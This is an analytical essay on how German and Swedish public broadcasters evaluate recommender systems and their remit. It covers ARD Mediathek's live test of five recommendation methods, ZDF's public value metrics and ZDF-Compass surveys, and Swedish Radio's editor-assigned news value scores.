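The catalogue is a questionable standard, because a page that matched it would devote 42% of its space to information. Much of that information consists of short news clips, which the team notes go out of date quickly, so editors are right to leave old ones off the front page. Measuring the catalogue by running time reduces the problem, since information then accounts for only 22%, but nothing in the treaty favours one baseline over the other.

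The catalogue also reflects the broadcaster's own decisions. If a broadcaster stopped making cultural programmes, its recommender could ignore culture and still be unbiased relative to the catalogue. The treaty requires advice, for example, but the platform had hardly any, or hadn't labelled it as such, so its absence from the recommendations couldn't be counted as a bias. De Zoeten and colleagues mention the shortage separately.

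Some programmes fit several categories. A satirical show about the budget counts only as entertainment in the study, although it may also inform viewers. The team assumes that such cases cancel out across categories, but this is uncertain on a platform where one category is so dominant.

### Did the recommendations cause the clicks?

The team also compared what people clicked on with what the platform had offered them, and added the programmes they found through search.

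| | Education | Information | Culture | Entertainment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editors' picks: shown | 16% | 6% | 8% | 69% |
| Editors' picks: clicked | 11% | 5% | 4% | 80% |
| Personalised picks: shown | 43% | 3% | 6% | 47% |
| Personalised picks: clicked | 38% | under 1% | 8% | 54% |
| Clicked after a search | 9% | 6% | 18% | 66% |

Only about a tenth of the clicks would have to change category to match the recommendations. The gap between the recommendations and the catalogue is much larger, so de Zoeten and colleagues conclude that users mostly consume what the platform recommends and that their own preferences matter comparatively little.

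That conclusion doesn't follow, because a recommender learns from what people clicked on before. Suppose that 80 of 100 viewers like only comedies and the other 20 like only documentaries. A system that has learned this shows comedies to the 80 and documentaries to the 20, and everyone clicks on what they see. The recommendations are 80% comedy and so are the clicks. The study's definitions would attribute all of the bias to the system, although it only copied the viewers' taste. Editors do something similar when they fill a page with programmes they expect to be popular.

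Different people may also use different parts of the platform. Someone looking for a documentary might scroll past the editors' highlights to the personalised row, which could explain part of the gap between 80% and 54% entertainment.

Clicks after a search are the study's best evidence of what people want without a recommendation. Two thirds of them went to entertainment, which made up 18% of the catalogue. Search doesn't measure taste alone, since people also look for programmes they have seen advertised or heard about from friends. But the result suggests that a page with less entertainment would have reduced demand for it much less than the team's conclusion implies.

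Culture received 18% of the clicks after a search, twice its overall share. The team reads this as a sign that both the editors and the algorithm underserve people who want cultural programmes. This is plausible, although people who search are probably more likely than others to have a particular concert or film in mind.

An experiment could settle whether showing people more culture causes them to watch more of it. The platform could randomly assign users to a page with 20% culture or one with 8%, then compare what they watch. De Zoeten and colleagues also propose real-world experiments.

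### Five groups on ARD Mediathek

ARD has run an experiment of this type, but it varied the recommendation method rather than the mix of categories. Its video platform, ARD Mediathek, reaches about 2.7 million people a day. In *Balanced Public Service Media Recommendation Trade-offs with a Light Carbon Footprint* (2025), Hauck, Huber and colleagues tested five ways of filling one recommendation list, which appeared on the app's front page and in the "My ARD" section. Most of the team works for ARD, and Marcel Hauck also co-wrote the study of the 2022 data.

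Three of the five methods were personalised. ItemKNN is a form of collaborative filtering that compares programmes instead of users. Two programmes count as similar if many of the same people watched both, and the system recommends those most similar to what a user has already watched. ALS represents each user and each programme with 600 numbers, chosen so that together they reproduce who watched what. Mult-DAE is a neural network trained to restore missing entries in viewing histories, which lets it suggest programmes a user hasn't seen. Of the other two groups of users, one received random subsets of a list of highlights chosen by editors, and the other received programmes drawn at random from everything the system was allowed to recommend.

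The team first tested the algorithms on stored data. Mult-DAE predicted people's viewing best, with an accuracy score (NDCG) of 0.099, against 0.095 for ALS and 0.094 for ItemKNN. The team then ran a two-week live test in spring 2025, randomly assigning 109,318 logged-in users to the groups.

| Group | Share of users | Click rate | Playback rate | Coverage | Diversity | Popular items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
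| Random | 5% | 0.95% | 36.8% | 100% | 0.71 | 44.5% |
| Editors' list | 5% | 1.20% | 32.7% | 3.6% | 0.64 | 98.0% |
| Mult-DAE | 30% | 3.60% | 44.7% | 74.4% | 0.60 | 84.2% |
| ALS | 30% | 3.60% | 45.3% | 70.4% | 0.62 | 80.8% |
| ItemKNN | 30% | 3.87% | 49.7% | 78.6% | 0.59 | 79.4% |

The playback rate is how much of a programme people watched on average after starting it. Coverage is the share of recommendable programmes that the system recommended to at least one user. The diversity score measures how much the programmes on a list differ from one another. The last column shows how many recommendations were for the most popular 2% of programmes, a measure of popularity bias.

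Personalised lists attracted at least three times as many clicks as the others, and because the team assigned users at random, the lists caused the difference. The three personalised methods did not differ significantly in click rate. ItemKNN had a significantly higher playback rate than every other group, though only modestly higher than ALS and Mult-DAE. A short clip is easier to finish than a film, so a system can raise its playback rate by recommending shorter programmes.

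Mult-DAE was the most accurate in the replay but had no advantage in the live test. Results from the many studies that rely on replaying stored data, including all the published tests of commonality, may therefore not hold in live use. Mult-DAE also took nearly four hours to train, compared with 14 minutes for ItemKNN.

The click rate of 1.20% probably understates how well ARD's editors choose programmes. Their list stayed the same for the whole two weeks, although they can change it on the real platform, and each user saw only a random part of it, in random order. The rate was not significantly different from the rate for programmes picked at random.

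### Random recommendations win

Hauck and colleagues call coverage, diversity and low popularity bias their "public value metrics". The random list scored best on all three but got the fewest clicks. They expected this and treat random selection as an upper limit for diversity, but the result also shows that these metrics have little to do with the remit, since nobody would claim that a broadcaster serves society best by choosing programmes at random. A random page would also be close to unbiased in the sense used by de Zoeten and colleagues, because its mix of categories would resemble the catalogue's.

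German law gives "public value" no fixed meaning that could fill this gap. Rhein, Dreyer and Schulz (2021), in *Rechtliche Vorgaben für die Gestaltung von Software öffentlich-rechtlicher Medienplattformen*, note that the term doesn't appear in the law on German public broadcasting. It came from the BBC, which used a "public value test" to assess new services before launch. Germany modelled its own test of new online services on the BBC's to resolve a dispute with the European Commission over state aid. The German test covers whether a service meets society's democratic, social and cultural needs, what it adds to competition between media, and what it costs, but not catalogue coverage.

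The metrics are more useful as a check on personalised systems, which tend to concentrate on a few hits. ItemKNN had the highest coverage and the lowest popularity bias of the three personalised methods, along with the highest engagement, so ARD didn't have to give up engagement to improve the other two in this test. However, ItemKNN had the lowest diversity score, and the team's conclusion that it contributes significantly to public value rests on its coverage and popularity bias.

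The random list's advantage also shrinks when people decide what to watch. Out of 10,000 recommendations, the random system made 5,550 for programmes outside the most popular 2%, and ItemKNN made 2,060. If each system's users clicked on popular and less popular programmes at the same rate, those recommendations would lead to about 53 clicks for the random system and 80 for ItemKNN. This is a rough estimate because the study doesn't report clicks by popularity, but it shows how a system that exposes people to more unfamiliar programmes can end up with fewer people watching them.

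### What 100% coverage covers

Coverage depends on how many recommendations a system makes, because each one can add a programme not yet recommended. Users in the test received 1,429,439 recommendations, about 13 each. If every group received its proportional share, the random and editorial groups had about 71,000 each and the personalised groups about 430,000 each, six times as many.

The three personalised groups were the same size, so the comparison between them is fair. The random system covered everything despite its small group, so there were probably no more than about 8,000 recommendable programmes, since 71,000 random draws from a larger pool would have missed some. The length of the editors' list limited their coverage. At 3.6% of such a pool, the list had fewer than 300 programmes, and 71,000 recommendations were enough to show them all. The unequal group sizes therefore matter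 only when comparing the personalised systems with the other two. In a group of 5%, the personalised systems' coverage would probably have been lower than 70% to 79%, though still far above the editors'. Diversity and popularity bias are averages, so a smaller group makes them less precise but doesn't systematically raise or lower them.

A larger limitation is that the system could recommend only part of the catalogue. It excluded, for example, news older than 48 hours and every episode of a series except the first one of the first season. The team explains that the remaining programmes were more popular than the catalogue as a whole. Of the programmes drawn at random from this pool, 44.5% were among the most popular 2% of the entire catalogue, so the pool can't have contained more than about 4.5% of the catalogue (2 divided by 44.5). "100% coverage" may therefore mean that ARD recommended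 fewer than one programme in twenty. A broadcaster could also raise its coverage by making the pool smaller.

Coverage doesn't reflect how many people saw a programme either. A documentary counts as covered whether it was shown once to one of 109,318 users or seen by all of them. This makes coverage almost the opposite of commonality, which falls to zero if a single user misses out.

### A diversity score that seems to run backwards

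Hauck and colleagues define diversity as the average similarity between the programmes on a list. They turn each programme's description into an embedding, a long series of numbers, so that programmes with similar descriptions get similar numbers. They compare every pair of programmes by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposites.

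On this definition, a high score means that the programmes are alike. Yet the paper treats the random list, which has the highest score (0.71), as the most diverse. *Effects of Human-curated Content on Diversity in PSM*, an earlier paper on ARD Mediathek by Hauck, Manzoor and Pagel, used the same kind of calculation and correctly stated that a value of 1 indicates low diversity.

The most likely explanation is that the published scores are 1 minus the similarity and the paper omits this step. The random list would then have an average similarity of 0.29 and ItemKNN's lists 0.41, which makes sense because ItemKNN selects programmes that resemble each other. If the scores were the raw similarities, ItemKNN would produce the most varied lists and random selection the least varied, which is hard to believe. Readers have to work out the direction of the scale for themselves, and it matters for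 a measure of public value.

The score also depends on who wrote the descriptions. The earlier paper used the overlap measure from the example of Ana and Ben to examine the themed rows on ARD Mediathek's film page during the first week of January 2023. The average similarity within a row was 0.21 with keywords written by the regional broadcasters that supplied the films, and 0.50 for the same films with keywords written by the platform's editors. For the row of short films, the similarity was 0.80 with the editors' genre labels and 0.13 with those from TMDB, a film database run by volunteers. Since the scores in the live test range only from 0.59 to 0.71, a different set of descriptions could well change their order.

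Like EILD, the score does not measure differences in opinion. Three debates on pensions with guests from every party would get a low diversity score because their descriptions are similar, although they would fit the treaty's rule on recommenders well.

### Popular programmes and common experience

The editors' list was by far the worst on two of the three metrics. It contained 3.6% of the recommendable programmes, and 98% of its recommendations were for the most popular 2% of the catalogue. But recommending a small number of popular programmes would also give people something in common.

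If the pool contains 5,000 programmes, the editors' list has 180. Two users in the random group, with 13 recommendations each, would have 0.03 programmes in common on average, so about one pair in 30 would share any. Two users with 13 programmes each from the editors' list would share 0.94 on average. The editors' list produces about 28 times as much overlap whatever the size of the pool, and the overlap would be even larger if ARD had shown everyone the same 13 programmes.

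Born considers both the recognition of difference and common experience necessary. Coverage and low popularity bias can help with the first, because they give programmes for smaller audiences a chance. But they count against common experience, and the ARD test had no other metric that rewarded it. A broadcaster that chose its recommender by these three metrics would steadily move its users towards separate pages and record this as an increase in public value.

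Popularity bias is also a partly circular measure when applied to editors. Programmes become popular in part because editors put them on the front page, and editors then score worse for choosing popular programmes. A better measure would compare a programme's popularity before and after its promotion, so that an editor who made an obscure documentary widely known would get credit for it.

Still, 98% is high. If the editors' highlights consist almost entirely of what people already watch, they give everyone common ground but rarely bring a neglected programme to a wide audience, which Ferraro and colleagues hoped editors would do. The random list did not do both either.

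### How far along the chain

The two studies cover the first three links of the chain from the catalogue to the citizen: what was in the catalogue, what the platform showed and what people clicked on. The 2022 data describe all three for one platform, but the record of the editors' picks has gaps. De Zoeten and colleagues point out that users may not have noticed every recommendation, and they couldn't establish the exact position of each one on the page. The ARD test provides stronger evidence on clicks, because it shows that changing the list changes how much people click. The effect was small in absolute terms. At 13 recommendations per user and a click rate of 3.87%, ItemKNN's list produced about one click for every two users over the two weeks.

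Neither study measured whether people from different parts of society watched the same programmes. In the 2022 data that would have been very difficult, because the broadcaster had randomly deleted half of the clicks to protect its users' privacy. The deletion hardly affects the share of clicks in each category, but if two users clicked on the same documentary, there is only a one in four chance that both clicks remain in the data. Hauck and colleagues had data on individual users, and the ARD Mediathek usage data they published might allow other researchers to count the programmes that pairs of users have in common.

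Neither study surveyed or interviewed users, so neither has evidence about the last link, a change in the people themselves. German law now includes that link. Section 26a of the version of the treaty published by BLM requires the broadcasters to develop indicators that allow comparable reviews of their services. The criteria include availability, use by the target groups, and the contribution of culture, education, information, advice and entertainment to the remit. Coverage, click rates and category shares could help measure these. Another criterion is the effect of the programmes on how individual users form opinions and on public discourse, and neither study offers a measure of that. An independent media council of six experts will evaluate the reviews and report every two years. If it finds shortcomings, the broadcasters have to discuss possible remedies, and the council assesses their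 response in its next report.

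## The ZDF-Compass

ZDF, Germany's national public television broadcaster, tries to measure changes in its viewers, which both German studies left out. Its engineers use one set of measures to judge the recommender on its streaming platform, ZDFmediathek. Its managers use a separate set, the ZDF-Compass, to judge the whole organisation. The ZDF-Compass includes surveys about what ZDF's programmes do for viewers.

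### Beyond clicks in ZDFmediathek

ZDF's recommenders do several jobs, which the developers call use cases. One is to fill a row of new programmes, another is to choose what plays when a video ends, and a third is to select programmes for the "stage" at the top of the page. *Personalization@ZDF* (Grün, 2023), a presentation by ZDF's personalisation team, reports that automatic recommendations accounted for half of the viewing that began on the start page. The team wanted to automate and personalise nearly all of ZDFmediathek while staying within ZDF's remit.

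*Translating the Public Service Media Remit into Metrics and Algorithms* (2022), the abstract of a conference talk on ZDF's system, states that there is no easy way to measure values such as fairness directly. The team therefore translates them into "public value metrics". It also writes model cards, short standard documents that describe a model, its data and its performance.

Two of the public value metrics, coverage and diversity, also appeared in the ARD test. The other two are novelty, which is how often the system recommends niche programmes, and serendipity, which is how often it recommends something outside a user's known interests. They are easy to confuse. Suppose that Ana, who watches crime dramas, nature documentaries and cookery shows, gets a page with five programmes:

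| Programme | Niche | Outside Ana's known interests |
|---|---|---|
| A hit crime series | No | No |
| A little-watched Icelandic crime film | Yes | No |
| The World Cup final | No | Yes |
| A little-watched opera recording | Yes | Yes |
| A popular cookery show | No | No |

If each metric is a share of the list, novelty and serendipity are both 40%. Replacing the opera with a second big football match would leave serendipity at 40% but lower novelty to 20%.

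Researchers usually call a recommendation serendipitous only if the user also likes it. ZDF's short definition doesn't include that condition, so a random list would score well, as it did on ARD's metrics. ZDF looks at viewing time and click rates alongside the public value metrics, and how much each one matters depends on the use case. For example, serendipity matters little after an episode of a series, when the system plays the next episode.

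ZDF explains its use cases, metrics and algorithms on a public website, where it also aims to be open about their weaknesses. It committed to disclosing the algorithms in ZDFmediathek in its 2023 report to the state parliaments, *Bericht gemäß § 31 Abs. 2 Medienstaatsvertrag*. Such disclosure lets outsiders criticise what the system is supposed to do, but they would still need data on what it shows people to check whether it works as described.

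### Giving less-seen programmes a trial

A recommender that learns only from past clicks is unlikely to show a programme that few people have seen. Suppose ZDFmediathek has shown a crime series 10,000 times and received 400 clicks (4%), and has shown a new documentary 50 times and received one click (2%). A system that always picks the programme with the higher rate will never show the documentary again. But one click in 50 is weak evidence, and the documentary's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from nearly 0% to about 11%.

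ZDF deals with this problem by using multi-armed bandits, algorithms named after slot machines. Like a gambler looking for the machine that pays best, they keep trying less familiar options. One common type shows the programme whose plausible click rate has the highest upper limit. Here that is the documentary, at 11% compared with 4.4% for the series. If the documentary's rate is still 2% after another 1,000 displays, its upper limit will have fallen to about 3%, and the system will go back to the series. The trial will have resulted in about 20 fewer clicks.

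On the stage, ZDF uses a bandit that takes the user's segment into account, so a documentary that does badly overall might still do well with people who watch a lot of history programmes. The aim is diversity for new users and serendipity for known ones. In the first results, the automated positions showed 150 different programmes a day, while editors kept control of other positions.

Grün also reports that the system recommended 20% of the catalogue every day and that people watched those programmes. This is a stricter measure than ARD's coverage, which doesn't require anyone to watch. In 2019 the team had already found that people were watching a far wider variety of programmes, including more niche ones. Adding randomness or forcing different programmes into a list even improved the business figures.

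Exploration gives a programme a trial, but if the algorithm's reward is a click, the algorithm will still favour a series that 4% of people choose and forget over a documentary that 2% choose and remember for years. Exploration can also reduce common experience, because fewer people see each programme when more of them share the top of the page. None of the four public value metrics would detect that loss, and none measures what viewers think or learn.

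### Section 31 and the duty to test quality

The ZDF-Compass covers more because the legal requirements expanded. Section 31 of the Interstate Media Treaty already required the public broadcasters to report every two years on how they fulfilled their remit and on the quality and quantity of their services. An amendment that took effect in July 2023 also required their supervisory boards to set quality standards and a standardised process for checking them, and required the broadcasters to hold a continuous dialogue with the public.

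Riemann studied how ZDF responded, using nine public and internal documents and interviews with seven people between February and April 2024. Six were managers or staff in central roles, and one was an outside expert on media quality. Riemann concludes that ZDF created the Compass mainly because of the expected change in the law, rather than to counter commercial metrics. The managers also wanted to bring scattered data together and stop departments from choosing flattering figures. Without agreed goals, one of them said, "you can of course cherry pick".

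ZDF's Television Council, which supervises its programmes, adopted revised quality guidelines in June 2023. Under the guidelines, for example, programmes must not leave out important facts to steer people's opinions, and should treat opposing positions as equally as possible. A separate self-commitment for 2023 and 2024 sets goals for the programmes, and the Compass supplies the figures for judging them.

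### Four circles

The Compass has four concentric circles, starting with usage. The table gives examples of the measures and of the targets for 2023 and 2024.

| Circle | Measures | Main data | Example of a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage | Viewing time, reach, market share, social media use | Records of use | Reach over 85% of the population each month |
| Quality | Diversity, credibility, accessibility, relevance to society, effect on the industry, reputation, programme ratings | Surveys, awards, counts of who appears on screen | Defend first or second place in 24 of 32 genres |
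| Impact | Whether programmes inform, educate, advise, entertain and convey culture | Surveys | Measure agreement for the first time |
| Acceptance | Value to the individual, value to society, willingness to pay | Surveys | Measure agreement for the first time |

The recommender appears in the second circle, under accessibility. ZDF aimed to make more of its catalogue visible through recommendations and to ask users on the platform what they thought of the recommendations. It also planned a way to measure how varied people's actual viewing was, which would go a step beyond scoring the diversity of recommendation lists.

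ZDF also measures quality by counting awards and partnerships with civil society groups, and it planned to use software to record the age and gender of people on screen. Experts told Riemann that the context in which people appear still gets too little attention. A programme that shows women only as victims would still raise the count of women on screen.

In the acceptance circle, ZDF asks people whether it is worth €4.69 a month, its share of the household charge, because of its value "to society and to me personally". This combines two opinions in one question, so someone who never watches ZDF but is glad that it exists would struggle to answer. It helps that ZDF also asks separately whether time spent with its programmes is well invested and whether they serve social cohesion.

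If reach falls below 85%, everyone can see that ZDF has missed its target. The impact target only required ZDF to ask the questions, so any result would have met it. That is reasonable for a first measurement, but the later targets need thresholds so that the Compass can show failure.

### "Conveying culture"

The survey items under "conveying culture" come closest to cultural citizenship. According to Riemann, people say how far they agree that ZDF's programmes portray cultural life, deal with values and beliefs, foster "a sense of community" and prompt conversations about subjects that matter to them.

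The last two items concern common experience. A programme that people discuss with others contributes more to this than one that only appears on their page. But none of the four items covers whether people like the respondent appear, or appear with dignity, which is central to Pakulski's definition. Other parts of the remit include related questions. Under "advise", people say whether they feel ZDF takes their concerns seriously, and under "educate", whether its programmes help them see things from other people's perspectives. A cultural citizenship score would therefore have to combine items from different parts of the remit.

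It would also have to report results separately for different groups. Suppose that 76% of the majority agree that ZDF takes their concerns seriously, but only 20% of a minority that makes up 5% of the population do. The national figure would be about 73%, which would hide the gap. In a survey of 1,000 people, only about 50 would belong to that minority, too few for a precise figure, so ZDF would need to interview extra people from smaller groups.

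Even if every group gave ZDF good ratings, these would still be opinions, and people who already feel part of a community may credit ZDF with that feeling. But the survey items are at least about the viewer, whereas commonality, RADio and ARD's metrics describe only lists of recommendations.

### Viewers as judges

Riemann's main finding is that ZDF judges its public impact mostly by the opinions of individual users. It gives less weight to whether journalists or scholars consider a programme educational than to whether people agree with statements such as "ZDF helps me better understand the world".

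The managers defended this choice, arguing that the user's perspective is essential to public acceptance and keeps ZDF from modelling itself on its competitors. One consultant to ZDF's boards spoke approvingly of the Compass's "brutal user perspective" and called the change a culture shock, because people in public broadcasting used to assume that whatever they made was quality by definition. The argument is partly democratic, since viewers pay for the service and editors are hardly neutral judges of their own work.

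But viewers don't choose the questions. ZDF consulted its editorial departments and three outside scholars and looked at the practice of other broadcasters, including the BBC and the Dutch NPO, before its management made the final decision. People can say how well ZDF meets a goal but, unlike in a citizens' assembly, can't help decide whether it is the right goal.

Some experts in Riemann's study also doubted that individuals can judge every aspect of a programme's quality or its effect on society. In an example from ZDF's own guidelines, viewers can't tell that a report left out an important fact unless they already know it, so a misleading report could get excellent credibility ratings. One person also can't easily know whether a programme made a country more cohesive.

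ARD relies more on content analysis, in which trained researchers classify programmes by fixed rules. *Programmprofile von Das Erste, ZDF, RTL, VOX, Sat.1 und ProSieben* (Maurer, 2025) presents a long-running example, which has compared the schedules of public and commercial television channels, including ZDF's, with legal programme requirements since 1985. It examines the mix of programmes and, separately, the content of the channels' information programmes.

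Content analysis could find the missing fact in the misleading report, but it can't show whether anyone watched or understood it. Each method can catch what the other misses, so a broadcaster has good reason to use both. If viewers trusted a programme that the analysts found one-sided, that disagreement would be useful to editors.

Sascha Hölig, a media researcher who advised the Television Council on the Compass, says in Leibniz-HBI's *Sascha Hölig on His Work on ZDF’s Self-Regulation Declaration* that the general questions about trust and credibility are rather broad. Trust in journalism also depends on which facts journalists select and how they put them in context. He adds that with so many key figures, it was sometimes hard to keep track of what each one could show.

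### Who answers the surveys

ZDF gets some of its answers from representative surveys, such as a six-monthly one by the polling organisation Forschungsgruppe Wahlen. Others come from ZDFmitreden, an online panel that ZDF launched in July 2023 and wants to expand to 50,000 members. Members register themselves, receive about one questionnaire a week and are not paid. ZDF weights their answers by characteristics such as gender, education and place of residence, and told the parliaments that the results would then be valid for citizens in general.

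Weighting can't guarantee that the panel's opinions match the population's. Suppose 60% of the population think that ZDF strengthens cohesion, and that these people are twice as likely to join a ZDF panel as everyone else. Then 75% of the panel will hold that opinion. If the same thing happens among men and women, graduates and non-graduates, in Berlin and in Bavaria, weighting will not change the figure. The bias could also run the other way if angry viewers are keener to join. The panel is more useful for comparing two programmes or following a change over time, provided that the type of person who joins stays the same.

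### Which figures count

The Compass has no formula for combining its circles. Riemann found that ZDF set clear priorities only within the usage circle, where viewing time and reach are the central metrics. How to weigh a gain in reach against a loss in credibility remains unresolved.

Without a single score, the Compass is harder for a hostile government to use against the broadcaster. But when nobody sets the weights, the figures available soonest tend to have the most influence. Usage data arrive every day, while surveys take time and money. Riemann therefore expects traditional metrics to keep dominating, although the Compass could in principle help ZDF avoid the neoliberal trap.

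The Compass describes ZDF as a whole, so the managers designed a smaller version for single programmes, the Format-Compass, and piloted it in a few editorial departments. Each programme's team first states the programme's main purpose, such as informing or entertaining, and its target audience, then selects usage metrics to match. Choosing the metrics in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result.

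The pilot left out the quality circle, partly for simplicity and partly because ZDF lacked the data, but ZDF intends to add it later. The gap matters most for political programmes, whose value to society is hard to measure and whose audiences may be small. One manager expected staff to keep having conversations that start with "Our show didn't perform today" and end with a demand for changes. Another said that some areas would lose out and that ZDF would have to consider whether it still needed them.

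These are predictions by people who designed or advised on the system. Riemann interviewed nobody who makes programmes under it, and the Compass was still in development, so the study can't show whether the Compass has changed any programme. The study does show what the managers were willing to give up when the full version proved too complicated.

### The 2025 reform

The reform treaty that took effect on 1 December 2025 introduced an outside body, the media council, to evaluate the broadcasters' internal reviews. Politik & Kultur's *Die Qualität im Blick* explains that each broadcaster's own board used to check its work, but nobody checked whether the system as a whole fulfilled the treaty. The media council grew out of a January 2024 proposal by the Future Council, an expert group appointed by the states.

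Section 31 of the treaty (Gesetze Bayern, *MStV*) still obliges the supervisory boards to set quality standards and standardised processes for checking them. The paragraph that used to require a biennial report from the broadcasters now requires the boards to oversee the remit and the budget. Three days after the reform took effect, ARD (2025) sent the state parliaments its self-commitment for 2025 and 2026 under the old wording. Section 26b requires the media council to follow current scientific standards in its reports and to publish them (*MStV*).

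The council could have trouble using the Compass, because the reform calls for indicators that allow comparable reviews, and ZDF's survey on whether people understand the world better is hard to compare with ARD's analysis of what its programmes contain. But the council also has to consider how programmes affect the formation of opinions, and it could start with ZDF's existing question about whether its programmes help people form their own opinion.

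### Results published in 2026

ZDF gave newer figures in its *Bericht an die Landesparlamente der Staatsvertragsländer über die wirtschaftliche und finanzielle Lage* (June 2026). About 83% of the population used ZDF each month, slightly less than the target for 2023 and 2024. In surveys, around 75% said its content was important for society, and 70% agreed that its journalism made an important contribution to preserving democracy. Sixty percent had great or very great trust that ARD and ZDF report truthfully.

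The 70% figure reflects people's opinions about ZDF's effect on democracy, so it can't be used as a measure of that effect. It also appears in a report containing a request that the states raise the monthly household charge by 28 cents, including 11 cents for ZDF. That is no reason to doubt the figures, but a broadcaster seeking more money has little incentive to emphasize its worst results.

Agreement is easier to interpret with something to compare it to. In a 2025 study that ARD, ZDF and Deutschlandradio carried out with two research institutes, 82% of people expected public broadcasting to contribute to social cohesion. When asked which institutions contributed a great deal, respondents put the three broadcasters fourth out of twelve, behind sports clubs, science and the Federal Constitutional Court but ahead of newspapers, commercial broadcasters and social media. Leibniz-HBI's *The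 Population’s View of ZDF’s Educational Function* describes a survey of 1,237 people that also covered both what they expected of ZDF in education and what they thought it delivered. Asking about expectations for every Compass item would show where the public thinks ZDF falls short of them.

### The 2026 review of ZDF's online services

In March 2026 the Television Council began a three-step test, the German counterpart of the BBC's public value test, to formally review planned changes to the online services of ZDF and two partner channels, 3sat and phoenix. The first step, which assesses whether a service meets society's needs, largely overlaps with the Compass's impact and acceptance circles. The council oversees both the test and the Compass.

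Civil society groups, including the digital policy association D64 and Wikimedia Germany, focused on that first step in D64's *Gemeinsame Stellungnahme zivilgesellschaftlicher Organisationen im Rahmen des Drei-Stufen-Tests* (2026). They argued from principle and cited no Compass results or recommender metrics. They wanted ZDF to make more of its content free to reuse and to move the Public Spaces Incubator, a project on online discussion with international partners, beyond its pilot phase. They also wanted ZDF to learn from research on how ranking methods can encourage constructive behaviour.

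The groups also asked for user profiles that work across ARD, ZDF and Deutschlandradio, so that personalisation would carry over from one broadcaster to another. Researchers could then count how many people from different parts of the population had watched the same programme on any of the platforms. This would require the broadcasters to keep viewing records, but the groups want personalisation to use as little data as possible.

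## Swedish Radio's news scores, set by editors

Swedish Radio's editors rate every news story before listeners hear it, whereas ZDF asks viewers what they think of its programmes after broadcast. Swedish Radio uses the ratings to decide which stories come first. Olle Zachrison, then its head of digital news development, described this "news values" system in a 2020 article for the London School of Economics.

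### Three ratings for every clip

Swedish Radio publishes its news online as audio clips of one or two minutes. It produced about 350 a day in 2023, according to *Technology and values aligned* (Kocik, 2023). The app and websites arrange the clips in playlists. In 2020 there were about 40, including a national one, one for each of the 26 local stations, and others for subjects such as sport and languages such as Arabic. Editors used to order every playlist by hand, moving stories up and down throughout the day.

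Under the new system, the duty editor gives each clip three ratings. The first is its news value, which can be extraordinary, large, standard or light. A large story is one that concerns many people or that Swedish Radio has exclusively. The second is its lifespan: short for traffic news, long for an investigation, and standard for most other stories. The third covers public service values, which the broadcaster calls "SR values". The editor considers whether the story:

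- comes from an area or community that Swedish Radio rarely covers
- includes the distinctive voices of people affected
- was reported on location
- conveys strong emotions
- contains compelling audio storytelling
- grew out of a dialogue with listeners

The software stores these ratings as metadata on each clip. An algorithm converts them into one score and sorts the playlist by it. The score starts to fall as soon as the clip is published. Local newsrooms began to rely on this automatic ordering in September 2020. Editors who disagree with the order can change a story's ratings, as Zachrison explained in Hamburg Media School's *Fünf Fragen an Olle Zachrison*.

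Unlike the recommenders at ARD and ZDF, this algorithm doesn't learn from what people play. Everyone who opens the same playlist at the same moment gets the same clips in the same order, so fragmentation between them is zero.

The first two criteria for SR values come close to Pakulski's idea that citizens have a right to be present in the culture. Strong emotions and good audio are not specific to public service, since a commercial station would want them too. A recommender that followed the deliberative model would even count strong emotions against a story. The checklist also has no criterion for whether the people in a clip appear with dignity or whether opposing views are included.

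### From ratings to a running order

Zachrison's article gives one figure, a starting score of 25 for a significant story with high SR values and a standard lifespan. The other point values in this example are invented to fit that score. Large news is worth 15 points, standard news 10, and each SR value 2. A clip loses 5 points an hour if its lifespan is standard, 10 if it is short, and 2 if it is long.

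A listener tells a local station that the health centre in a small northern town is about to close. A reporter drives there, records in the waiting room, and interviews two elderly patients who will have to travel 90 kilometres to see a doctor. The editor rates the story large and ticks every SR value except strong emotions, so the story starts with 25 points. The station publishes it at 8:00, along with a desk-written clip on the regional budget and a report from the scene of a road accident. At 10:00 the station adds a clip about a village school.

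| Clip | News value | SR values | Lifespan | 8:00 | 9:00 | 10:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health centre | Large | 5 | Standard | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| Regional budget | Large | 0 | Standard | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Road accident | Standard | 1 | Short | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| Village school | Standard | 3 | Standard | – | – | 16 |

At 10:00 the village school story moves into first place, although it is smaller and has fewer SR values. This matches Zachrison's account, in which an ordinary new story overtakes a bigger one after a couple of hours.

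The health centre story and the budget story have the same news value, so the health centre story's 10-point lead comes entirely from its SR values. When scores fall by 5 points an hour, that lead keeps it near the top for two extra hours. If every score fell twice as fast, it would get only one extra hour. If the editor had given it a long lifespan, it would still have 21 points at 10:00 and would still lead. How much the system favours public service journalism therefore depends on both the checklist and the rate of decay, and an outsider would need to know both to judge it.

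### Higher scores and more listening

Swedish Radio's figures for the system's success measure listening. Kocik reports that stories with SR values get 28% more engagement. In The Fix's *What can newsrooms learn from Swedish Radio AI strategy?*, Zachrison cited an analysis of 32,600 clips, about three months' output, in which clips with both a high news value and a high SR value had 30–40% higher listenership. Neither article gives the comparison group for its figure.

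The comparison is a problem because the score also decides where a clip appears. Suppose the first clip in a playlist always gets 1,000 listeners and the fifth always gets 700, whatever they are about. A high-scoring clip in first place would then have about 43% more listeners than a lower-scoring clip in fifth, even if nobody cared about SR values. Major news also attracts listeners regardless of SR values, so the useful comparison is between major stories with high and low SR values in the same position. Swedish Radio could get a more reliable answer by randomly swapping neighbouring clips for some users and recording how many people played each one.

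Swedish Radio left audience data out of the score but used it as evidence that the score worked. If the effect is real, it should reassure editors who worry that public service journalism drives people away, but it doesn't show that listeners learned anything or felt better represented.

### What reporters did differently

There is better evidence that the system changed how journalists worked. Zachrison wrote that the broadcaster's own evaluation found reporters leaving the office more often, but gave no figures. Torbjörn Rolandsson and colleagues found something similar in their ethnographic fieldwork at Swedish Radio from 2018 to 2023, published as *From algorithmic value to journalistic practice* (2026).

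The paper is about distinctiveness, a public broadcaster's obligation to offer something that others don't. Swedish Radio's funding conditions, quoted in *Public service-redovisning 2025* (Sveriges Radio, 2026), its annual report on its remit, require it to work on indicators of the quality and distinctive character of its programmes. A reporter with a clip to finish by noon can act on a checklist that gives credit for reporting on location much more easily than on that requirement.

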